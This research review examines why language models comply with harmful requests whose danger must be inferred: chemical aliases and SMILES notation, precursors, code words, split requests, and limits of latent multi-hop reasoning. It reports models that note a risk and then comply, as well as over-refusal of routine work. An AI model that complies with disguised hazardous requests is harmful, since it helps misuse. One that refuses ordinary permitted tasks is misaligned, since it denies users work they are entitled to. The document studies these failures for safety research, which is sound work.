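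Six models trained on scientific text had rates between 59.3% and 91.5%, all above the median for general models. These models may recognise more technical names and still refuse less, so ignorance of the names may not be the main problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest that specialist training weakens earlier refusal training, or that developers add too little refusal training afterwards.

### How much of the failure comes from the name?

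SoSBench's headline rates pool prompts that name the hazard plainly with prompts that don't, so they don't show the effect of a technical or coded name separately. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the prompts, and it classed 28.0% as plain language, 62.2% as using technical terms, formulas or codes, and 9.8% as requiring professional knowledge to understand.

These shares put some limits on how much of the violation rate the name can explain. DeepSeek-R1 violated the policy on 84.9% of all prompts. Even if it did so on every prompt in the two harder groups, which make up 72% of the total, the remaining 12.9 points must come from plainly named hazards. The model therefore violated the policy on at least 46% of the plain prompts, where there was no alias to resolve. For GPT-4.1, the limits are too wide to be useful, since its violation rate could be anywhere from 31 to 70% on the harder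 groups and from 0 to 100% on the plain prompts. A second version of every prompt with the plain name would separate the effect of the alias from everything else, but the headline rates include no such control.

Many prompts also ask for something openly harmful, whatever the hazard is called. The AdvBench templates came from categories such as misinformation and physical harm, and GPT-4.1 classed 37.1% of the finished prompts as "misuse writing". A model can often refuse such a request without knowing what the technical term means, so if it complies, it may have failed to refuse an explicitly harmful request.

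How the prompts were selected also affects the rates. Jiang and colleagues tried each candidate prompt on three small models with weak safety training, using a filter designed to drop prompts that drew no harmful answer from any of them. This probably makes the rates higher than an unfiltered set would give. It may also remove prompts with the most obscure names, since a small model whose training data lacked a term is less likely to give a harmful answer about it.

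The judge's labels matched human labels on 85% of the answers checked, which is accurate enough to separate Claude 4 Sonnet from DeepSeek-R1 but not to rank models whose scores differ by only a few points. Inspect Evals' *SOS BENCH*, a public implementation of the test, uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge, so its scores may not match the published ones.

A yes-or-no judgment also treats all violations as equal. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, object that existing benchmarks, SoSBench among them, rely on templated prompts, and that SoSBench leans towards less severe hazards. They score each answer as

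*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

*H* is the severity of the hazard, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. *E* measures how usable the answer is, and *N* measures how much it adds to what the public can easily find, each from 1 to 4. A vague answer about a minor hazard might score 2 × 1 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 0.5, while the worst possible answer scores 5. SoSBench could count each of these answers as one violation.

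Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate answers to 173 questions. The raters agreed much more closely on usability (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81) and novelty (0.77) than on a single overall harm score (0.57). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This suggests that part of the disagreement with SoSBench's judge comes from what the judge is asked to decide.

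### Newer models

SoSBench scores for 2026 models do not seem to be public. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends that models refuse at least 80% of the benchmark's biology prompts. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers models from 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025, found that only 15% of models refused more than 80% of these prompts, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. In chemistry, 30% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts.

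SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this 2026 OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best systems, helped by safeguards outside the model, refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. These prompts weren't specifically about aliases, so the result mainly shows that a recent model still didn't refuse every high-risk biology request.

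The tasks in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* come closer to requiring a model to infer harm. The benchmark has 46 tasks that resemble real research but conceal a biological hazard, and 61 routine tasks adapted from published work. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 1 to 62% on the concealed hazards and from 7 to 74% on the routine tasks. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as concealed hazards. A model that refuses in response to biology terms would produce this pattern, because the same terms appear in both kinds of task.

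### The same compound by name and by notation

In *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the plain-name control that SoSBench lacks. They asked models how to make 633 restricted compounds and 633 legitimate ones, using five wordings for each, then repeated the questions with a SMILES string in place of the name. SMILES notation writes a molecule's structure as a line of text; aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. The wording is the same for restricted and legitimate compounds, so only the compound's identity distinguishes the requests a model should refuse.

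The results below are the shares of requests that the models blocked. The figures for legitimate compounds are 100% minus the share that Zhang and colleagues report as answered.

| Model | Restricted, by name | Restricted, by notation | Legitimate, by name | Legitimate, by notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 98.5% | 80.4% | 65.6% | 72.5% |
| Llama 2 | 94.6% | 80.0% | 51.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 12.9% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
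| Llama 3 | 75.2% | 10.4% | 29.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.2% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o blocked 78% of restricted compounds when they were given by name but only 13% when they were given in notation, while the share of legitimate compounds it blocked hardly changed. A general loss of caution would have lowered both rates. Claude 3 seems to have handled notation much better, but it blocked nearly as many legitimate compounds as restricted ones. With names, every model blocked restricted compounds more often than legitimate ones. With notation, that gap was eight points for Claude 3 and one point for Llama 2, and the other four models blocked legitimate compounds more often.

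The scoring makes the exact figures unreliable. An answer counted as blocked if it contained a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous", or if a GPT judge found no method in it. A full method with a warning at the end could count as blocked, and so could a failed attempt to help. This may explain why some models "blocked" more legitimate compounds than restricted ones. Zhang and colleagues also did not check whether the methods were correct. GPT-4o may have written useless answers when it couldn't interpret a string, in which case the fall in blocking overstates the danger.

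The models in this test are now old, but there is some evidence that somewhat newer ones also struggle to translate between names. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short questions about individual chemistry skills. The models correctly turned common names into systematic ones 44.5 to 78.8% of the time, and into SMILES 29.4 to 56.6% of the time. Recognising an alias requires the opposite step, from the technical form to the familiar one, which may well be easier because a model can recognise a structure without being able to write it out perfectly. The sample is also small, with 30 questions on naming and structure.

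### When a model knows the molecule but not the fact

*Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) uses a benchmark called ChemIDBench, which asks models harmless questions about approved drugs, changing only the drug's name. The paper found a less obvious failure than not recognising the name, though that could also explain a low refusal rate under a technical name.

The study started with 3,025 drug molecules from a public database. After removing salts, mixtures, duplicates and other unclear cases, it kept the 896 that had a known medical use, a common name, a systematic name and a SMILES string. It tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of them specialised in chemistry. Some questions were about facts, such as what the drug treats. Others were about features a reader can work out from the structure, such as whether the molecule contains a benzene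 ring, a ring of six carbon atoms found in aspirin and many other drugs.

| Model | Use, from common name | Use, from systematic name | Use, from notation | Ring, from common name | Ring, from notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 76.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 65.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 71.0% | 84.3% |

ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry model, recalled a drug's use 38.8% of the time from its common name and 2.1% from its notation. All seven models showed the same drop, and none scored above 3.7% from notation. But all of them were better at finding the ring from notation than from the common name, so difficulty reading the notation doesn't fully explain the drop. Recall of a drug's use was little better from the systematic name, with a best score of 9.5%, so the problem extends to names made up of ordinary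 words and syllables.

Saadi and Wang next checked whether the models had recognised the molecules. In one test, a model saw a drug's SMILES string and had to choose between the right name and a wrong one, three times with a different wrong name each time. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B chose correctly all three times for 576 of the 896 drugs. For these 576, it recalled the drug's use 42.7% of the time when given the name and 4.0% when given the SMILES string. Guessing would get all three choices right for one drug in eight, or about 112 of the 896, so some of the 576 may be lucky guesses, but too few to account for the difference.

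In a stricter test, the model itself had to write each drug's common name. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B named 62 drugs, and it recalled the use of 25 of them from the name but only two from the notation. The older ChemDFM-v1.5-8B named 72 drugs and recalled 14 uses from the name and six from the notation. The other models passed this test for at most seven drugs each, so the strict result comes mainly from these two chemistry models.

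A model may be able to identify what a name refers to when asked directly, but not do so when answering another question. The rough formula above does not distinguish between these two abilities. Saadi and Wang call this a binding failure, because the model has the name and the fact but does not reliably connect them.

To check that the knowledge was really there, they wrote the common name next to the notation. In the six models with reported results, this recovered 91.8 to 99.4% of the loss, where

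recovery = (accuracy with both − accuracy with notation) / (accuracy with name − accuracy with notation)

Adding the name to the notation raised ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's accuracy from 2.1% to 36.3%, compared with 38.6% for the name alone in this comparison. The high recovery is unsurprising, because a model can ignore the notation and read the name, but it rules out the possibility that the models lacked the facts.

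An intervention inside the models gives stronger evidence. Saadi and Wang ran the same question twice, once with the common name and once with the notation, and copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from the first run into the second. At the most effective layer, this closed 76 to 138% of the gap in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, as measured by log probability. A figure above 100% means the copied state helped more than the name had. Copying a state from a prompt about a different drug with a different use made the correct answer less likely. The common name thus puts the model in a state from which it can retrieve the fact, which the notation alone usually fails to do.

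### Repairing the link

Saadi and Wang tested whether changing a fact under one name also changed it under another. Using a drug's common name, they edited a model to give a false medical use for the drug, then asked for the drug's use by its chemical notation. In six of eight combinations of model and editing method, the false answer was not reliably more common for the drug's notation than for unrelated molecules.

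Their own repair method, Binding Self-Distillation, trains the connection instead of the fact. Two copies of the same model read the same notation, but only the first copy, the teacher, also sees the common name. The second, the student, learns to match the teacher's predictions by minimising

*D*(*P*(next words | notation and name) ‖ *P*(next words | notation))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The training text contains no answers to the test questions. After training, the student receives only the notation.

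After the repair, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B gave an average of 0.87 correct facts per drug on 389 selected drugs, up from 0.05 before it and compared with 1.01 when given the name. Qwen2-72B rose from 0.01 to 0.85 on the drugs selected for it, compared with 1.34 when given the name. The repair mostly preserved existing skills, and both models kept their answers to the ring question in more than 90% of cases.

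The repair needed a separate small set of trained weights for each drug, and Saadi and Wang leave to future work whether it can extend to molecules the model was not trained on. Someone using this method for safety would have to list the dangerous molecules in advance, and could then look up their names instead. In the study, adding the common name from a database closed 84 to 99% of the gap across 2,955 pairs of a drug and a type of fact.

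### Does the same failure affect refusal?

ChemIDBench tests whether models know what medicines are for and does not test refusal, so its relevance to harmful requests is only a plausible hypothesis. A substance's danger, like its medical use, is often a fact about the substance itself. If a model recalls such facts mainly from the common name, it may refuse a request that uses that name but comply with one that uses chemical notation. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but they did not check whether their models could identify the compounds, and GPT-4o may have failed to identify them from the notation at all.

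The editing result suggests that a refusal learned under one name may not carry over to another, since new facts often don't. Developers could train on more names, but they would have to know which ones to include, and a model might learn to refuse every unfamiliar string. Claude 3 and Llama 2 came close to doing that in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

A binding failure could also make a model less dangerous, because the details needed to misuse a substance may be just as hard for the model to recall from notation as the warning is. The ring results give some reason to doubt this, since notation helped the models with questions they could answer from the structure. Whether a binding failure makes a model more or less dangerous overall will depend on the request, and none of these studies measures both effects.

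Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving models the same requests with the technical name alone and with the plain name beside it, for both restricted and legitimate substances. If adding the plain name restores refusals only for the restricted substances, the missing connection is a large part of the problem. If models comply either way, as DeepSeek-R1 did with many plainly named hazards, better recognition of names will not be enough.

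The models in ChemIDBench are also much weaker than the best current ones, which may have fewer such gaps or work out what the names refer to while reasoning. Whether a model can make both hops before it writes anything is a general question about latent reasoning.

### Precursors

Even when a precursor's identity is clear, recognizing the danger requires inferring what someone can make from it, as wine is made from grape juice. A technical name for the precursor would add another inference, from the name to the substance.

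*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to this problem but doesn't test it directly. It studies models that can take both text and a molecule's structure as input, with the structure given as a graph whose points are atoms and whose lines are bonds. Its benchmark has 3,702 examples covering 618 hazardous molecules. The examples include harmful requests for procedures, legitimate requests about the same molecules, and ordinary chemistry tasks, so a model can't succeed by refusing whenever it recognises a hazardous molecule.

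One of the tested models, Omni-Mol v2, tried to answer 50% of the harmful requests when it had only text and 92% when it also had the molecule's graph. Adding the graph lowered the rate for a second model, ReactXT, from 83% to 46%, but it also made ReactXT much worse at ordinary chemistry, so the model may just have been less able to respond.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small add-on for these models while leaving most of the original weights alone. The training minimises four errors together:

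*L* = *L*(answer) + λ₁*L*(alignment) + λ₂*L*(hazard) + λ₃*L*(intent)

The first term rewards the desired answer. The second brings the model's internal representations of text and graphs closer together. The last two each train a classifier, one to detect hazardous molecules and the other to detect requests for a practical procedure. The λ values set the weight of each extra term.

After this training, Omni-Mol v2 attempted none of the harmful requests with text alone and 2% with the graph. It refused only 1% of legitimate requests about hazardous molecules. But it refused 16% of ordinary tasks with text and 11% with graphs, though it had refused none before. For ReactXT, refusals of ordinary tasks rose to more than a third.

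The two classifiers show why precursors are harder. A model can learn from correct labels that a request asks for a procedure and that the molecule in it is harmless, even though the product is dangerous. To catch this, the model would need to judge what the procedure produces. The main results do not separate precursors from finished hazards, so they don't show whether the training helps with precursors. Public evidence on precursors is limited, and SafeMol's success on listed hazardous molecules is weak evidence that it would succeed on harmless-looking ingredients. Over-refusal would also matter more for precursors, since many have everyday uses.

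### Coded words

A technical name usually refers to one thing, and a reader can look it up, but a code word often has an ordinary meaning too. Suppose a family calls their grandmother's surprise party "the dentist" so they can discuss it in front of her. If she asks the family's shared assistant what time the dentist is on Saturday, it should avoid giving the party away if it knows the code, but otherwise it will look in the calendar and tell her the time.

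An assistant cannot know a code that a family agreed on privately unless someone explains it in the conversation. Applying the explanation to a later request then takes one extra step of inference. Widely used slang is an intermediate case. The coded meaning probably appeared in the model's pretraining data, but the ordinary one usually appeared far more often, and the model must infer from context which one the user intends. Coded hate speech raises the same difficulty because the words may be offensive only to readers who know what a group uses them to mean.

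SoSBench's search for synonyms included colloquial names, but its headline rates pool them with formulas and other technical terms, so they don't isolate slang. *You Know What I'm Saying* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested harmful requests that left part of their meaning for the model to infer from context. It reported that four leading models of the time carried out an average of 92% of 100 such requests within 20 attempts each.

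The lookup that worked for drugs would be much less reliable for code words. A slang dictionary can list the possible meanings of "the dentist", but the assistant would still have to work out which one applies. If it refused every request containing the phrase, it would also refuse people who wanted help with a toothache.

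## Can a model combine two facts before it starts to answer?

A model that writes out a chain of thought can first write that 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid is aspirin, then use that fact to infer the risk of bleeding. A model that answers immediately has to take both steps by latent reasoning, which is inference within the model's computation, without written steps. If it doesn't connect the two facts, it has no grounds for refusing or warning.

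Combining the facts before answering matters more for refusals than for warnings, because a refusal usually comes in the opening words. A model that misses the danger of the satay lunch will still list peanuts among the ingredients. Once "peanuts" is in its answer, the model can use that word to recognize the danger and add a warning, but by then it has already written part of the recipe.

### Two lookups in a row

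Researchers mostly study latent reasoning with harmless trivia called two-hop questions. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Completing it takes two facts:

performer(Imagine) = John Lennon

spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono

The question never names Lennon. The bridge fact is that he performed the song. The model has to produce his name as the output of one lookup and then use it as the input of the next:

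spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono

The aspirin request has the same form, since the model must identify the substance before it can recall what the substance does. The satay request is different because the model can recall the facts about the sauce and the pen in either order, or both at once, and then combine them.

Order matters because a language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. Each layer refines the model's representation of every token and passes it to the next. In a standard model, later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones until the model writes a word, which then enters at the first layer like the rest of the text. If the model writes "John Lennon" as part of its reasoning, the name therefore becomes input for the second lookup. Without written reasoning, the model has to do both lookups in one pass through the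 layers.

### Hopping too late

Biran and colleagues tested whether six open models represent Lennon internally. They took a model's representation of the word "Imagine" at one layer and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe the inserted representation. If the model described John Lennon, the bridge had already formed at that layer. Among questions that the models answered correctly, this method found the bridge in 46 to 75% of cases. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at around layer 8 on average and the final answer at around layer 17.

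This suggests a way to fail while knowing both facts. If Lennon's name forms only after the layers that store whom he married, the model can't look up his spouse. In symbols, latent reasoning needs

layer where the bridge forms < layer that holds the next fact

To test this, Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong even though it knew each fact separately. They copied a representation from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there, so that the layers in between could use the later result. At least one such copy produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of these questions.

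So the models often had the information they needed, but the percentages are generous because a question counted as a success if any one pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Direct evidence that the bridge forms too late is mixed. In four of the six models, it formed later in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it formed slightly earlier.

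Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work hop by hop. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable around layer 4 on average, before the first bridge, which became readable between layers 5 and 6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the answer. However, readings from such early layers are noisy, and the reversal did not occur on two-hop questions, so models may still work hop by hop on those.

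### The same fact as output and as input

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.) One pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to train the models to combine the facts. For another 243, it included only the separate facts.

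The models recalled those separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance.

Facts stored in the wrong order across the layers can't fully explain this. If that were the only problem, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each chain into the lower layers and the second into higher ones, but that didn't help.

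The models did better when one of the facts was real. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to identify who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but correctly answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it always combined the facts it could recall, we would expect about 64% (0.99 × 0.65). It therefore failed on roughly two thirds of the questions for which it could recall both facts. It could not have memorised the answers it got right, because the people were invented.

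Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because the bridge plays a different role in each fact. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from Hay as a word in the text. Neither teaches it to start from the internal representation that it produced as an output.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in small models that they trained from scratch. Their main model had 8 layers and learned 40,000 invented facts. In training, 95% of these facts also appeared in two-hop questions, which combined two facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, even when the first had not. Accuracy stayed near chance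 when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

For example, when a model learns who Lennon's spouse is as a single fact, his name is available from the first layer. The lower layers find "Yoko Ono", and the upper layers only have to turn that into a word. In the two-hop question, his name first appears halfway through the layers, and the remaining layers have never learned to look up a spouse.

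Zhang and colleagues fixed this by looping the model, so that the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four. The bridge then reaches layers that can already look up facts. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the model had practised only the first fact, and to 84% when it had practised neither. On real facts in ordinary language, looped models scored 74 to 79% and 62 to 66% in the same two cases. Copying late results into early layers, as Biran and colleagues did, may work for the same reason.

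For refusal, the second fact is usually the danger. A model may be able to use the fact that aspirin makes bleeding more likely when it reads the word "aspirin", but not when it has worked out internally that the drug is aspirin. That would fit the ChemIDBench results, where adding a drug's common name to its notation restored most of the lost facts.

### Countries and years

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model reasoned. Many texts mention Yoko Ono near "Imagine", so a model can learn to go straight from one to the other. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They kept 7,232 questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and dropped questions that a model could answer with part of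 the wording missing. Their measure is

composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / questions where the model knows both facts

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among 41 models. They scored 84.5% and 82.6% when the bridge was a country, but only 5.7% and 6.7% when it was a year. One of the paper's year questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, where the bridge is 1984. Composability was about three times as high on a comparison set without the precautions against shortcuts.

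GPT-4o's overall score was 7.6% without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. These scores mostly reflect questions where the bridge is a year, which make up 96% of the test. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, so the high scores on those come from a small sample. Neither result is much evidence about technical names or precursors, which the test doesn't include.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may have seen facts about countries combined more often during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' finding about practice makes this plausible. If so, a model's ability to infer a danger without writing out its steps may vary just as much from one kind of hazard to another.

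### Newer models

In tests from January 2026, models had to immediately answer questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?"

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, so lack of knowledge was not the obstacle for that model at least. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4, so newer models don't always do better.

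Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got their scores in the table with the help of filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Filler gives a model more tokens to compute over but no more layers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Gemini's figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, and the workaround may not have suppressed it every time.

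Models were much better at recalling two separate facts than at chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, 89% of the time, but it scored 36% on similar questions that also asked which element has the sum as its atomic number. Opus 4.5 fell from 86% to 7%. A model that answers immediately may therefore recognize the danger in the satay lunch more often than in the aspirin request, which requires chaining facts.

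Hops are also much easier when the prompt supplies the facts. When the prompt included tables of the possible answers to each step, and repeated both the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It could solve these by matching text from one table to the next, without recalling any facts.

Smaller models can fail even then. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The models read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. When asked for a birth year that took two steps to find, the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

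GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have moved well beyond the January results. Subramani wrote 24 questions, told the model to answer without reasoning, and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ only in how they identify Belgrade, and each row of the table adds a hop:

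| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and GPT-5.6 Sol's at two or three. The study was informal and used only 24 questions, and Astra may sometimes have reached an answer without taking every step. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

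The reason for the jump is unclear. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, relays a report by The Information that the model is a looped transformer, which runs information through the same block of layers several times. Raschka treats this as a rumour. Subramani thinks looping could explain the result, because it gives a model repeated chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. He says OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence, which he doesn't consider an explanation.

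More layers alone would probably not be enough to let a model combine two facts before it starts to answer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. This depth limits a model's latent reasoning but doesn't measure how much of that limit the model uses. Subramani estimates that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet GPT-4 could barely manage two hops of latent reasoning.

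### Would better latent reasoning lead to more refusals?

No published study seems to measure latent reasoning and refusal on the same items, so the link between them is an inference. Better latent reasoning could reduce harm or increase it, depending on whether the model needs the hidden conclusion to help.

For the satay lunch, it doesn't. A model can write a perfectly good recipe without noticing the allergy. Let *c* be the chance that the model combines the facts in time, and *a* the chance that it then refuses or warns. If it gives the recipe in every other case,

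P(harm) = 1 − *c* × *a*

If a harmful request arrives in pieces or in code, the model can't do what the user wants until it has worked out what that is. In that case,

P(harm) = *c* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose *a* is 50% and *c* rises from 30% to 60% in a newer model. Harmful answers to requests like the satay one fall from 85% to 70%, but harmful answers to requests in pieces or in code rise from 15% to 30%. Better latent reasoning reduces both kinds of harmful answer only if *a* also rises enough.

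In the split requests that Fu and colleagues tested, the prompt mostly supplied the facts. The models they tried on harmless objectives could put the pieces together almost without error. For those models, *c* was probably already high, so better latent reasoning would have done little to improve refusal. It could help more with aliases and precursors, where the model must recall the missing facts.

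Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both latent reasoning and responses to requests whose danger must be inferred, but comparing the two models can't show whether the first improvement contributed to the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safer responses in severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request. These include conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. However, OpenAI also changed the safety training, and Astra can write out its reasoning in ordinary use, so either could explain the safer responses.

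## Do models miss the harm, or see it and carry on?

A model may carry out a request whose harm must be inferred for one of three reasons. It could not combine the facts, it combined them but did not judge the result harmful, or it judged the result harmful and complied anyway. Developers need to know which, because better reasoning would help a model that can't combine the facts but might not help one that already recognizes the harm.

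Refusal rates alone can't separate these explanations. Let *c* again be the chance that a model combines the facts in time, *j* the chance that it then judges the result harmful, and *r* the chance that it acts on that judgment. Then

P(refuses or warns) = *c* × *j* × *r*

A model that responds well 30% of the time might always combine the information in a request correctly and act on its judgment, but judge the danger correctly only 30% of the time. Another model might recognise every danger but act on only 30% of them. Both would get the same overall score, so researchers have to measure each step separately.

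### Can models combine the facts?

Fu and colleagues tested the combining step with matched harmless versions of their split requests. For each harmful request, they put a harmless one from the same field through the same procedure and checked whether the model recovered the intended objective. These are the results for four pieces with an unstated bridge fact, in 64k tokens of text:

| Model | Harmless objectives recovered | Safety ratio on harmful ones |
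|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 95% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 14% |

GPT-oss-20b recovered every harmless objective but fully carried out 60% of the harmful ones. With two pieces, the contrast was even greater for Gemini 3 Flash, which recovered every harmless objective but had a safety ratio of 2%.

The reported accuracies are all multiples of five, which suggests that each condition had only about 20 harmless items. If so, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 86%. But even 86% would be much too high for these safety ratios to be explained by models failing to combine the information.

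The harmful answers are further evidence. An answer counts as unsafe only if it fulfils the original request, which no single piece states, so a model that is bad at combining facts looks safer in this test.

However, a model might put every piece in order in its answer without working out what they add up to, and so never judge whether the result is harmful. The closing question invites this kind of answer because it asks for a complete procedure.

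The results also don't apply to requests like the satay lunch, where failing to combine the facts leads directly to a harmful answer, or to requests involving aliases or precursors, where the model has to recall the missing fact.

### What the written reasoning reveals

To find out whether models failed to judge the harm or ignored their own judgment, Fu and colleagues examined the reasoning GPT-oss-20b wrote before answering. They sorted its unsafe answers using categories from Mao and colleagues' work on jailbreaks. The analysis covers 900 answers to inferred requests in 16k tokens of text, with the model set to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

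| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Failed to identify the harm | Warned, then complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually combined the pieces and showed no sign of noticing that the result was harmful. High effort cut these failures by more than four fifths but only halved the cases where the model warned and then complied, so the share of unsafe answers that came with a warning rose from 22% to 43%. More reasoning seems to help a model notice harm more than it helps the model act on what it notices.

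GPT-oss-20b failed in two different ways on one request in the paper, depending on its reasoning effort. At low effort, it listed the steps of a software attack and wrote nothing about harm. At medium effort, it recalled a rule against helping with wrongdoing, decided that a description was allowed, and gave the steps with advice to use them responsibly. At high effort, it went back and forth over the same rule and then refused.

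Fu and colleagues set the effort level themselves, so they can attribute the rise in safe answers to effort. The reason for the rise is less certain because the trace analysis is observational, and they note that better recognition of harm may not be the only cause. The low-effort traces are only about 50 words long, which leaves little room to mention a danger. In some of the answers counted as failing to identify the harm, the model may have recognized it without writing it down.

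Warning the user and then complying isn't always a failure either, as the satay recipe shows. Fu and colleagues' requests ask for things that no warning would make safe, so it makes sense to count it as a failure in their test, but doing so would be wrong for many requests from careless users.

### The effect of a reminder

A separate experiment also suggests that models often fail to judge what they have inferred. Fu and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message) asking the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. Averaged over the inferred forms and all three lengths, the safety ratio rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2.

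The reminder contained no information about the requests, so the models must already have had the knowledge they needed. But it could have worked either by making them check their conclusions or by making them more cautious about everything, so Fu and colleagues also tested it on 100 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Over-refusal rose from 4.7 to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3 to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, so some of their improvement may come from general caution. For GPT-4.1, over-refusal fell from 3.3 to 1.7% while the safety ratio rose by 56 points. General caution can't easily explain both changes, so GPT-4.1 is the best evidence here for a failure to judge.

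Even with the reminder, GPT-4.1 fully carried out about a quarter of the requests whose danger had to be inferred. The experiment doesn't show whether the model still missed the harm in those cases or noticed it and complied.

### Why jailbreaks give the opposite result

Mao and colleagues found almost the reverse of the low-effort result. They sampled 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and used one model to detect harmful answers and another to check whether the reasoning had identified a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the tested model's reasoning had identified a risk before the model complied. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

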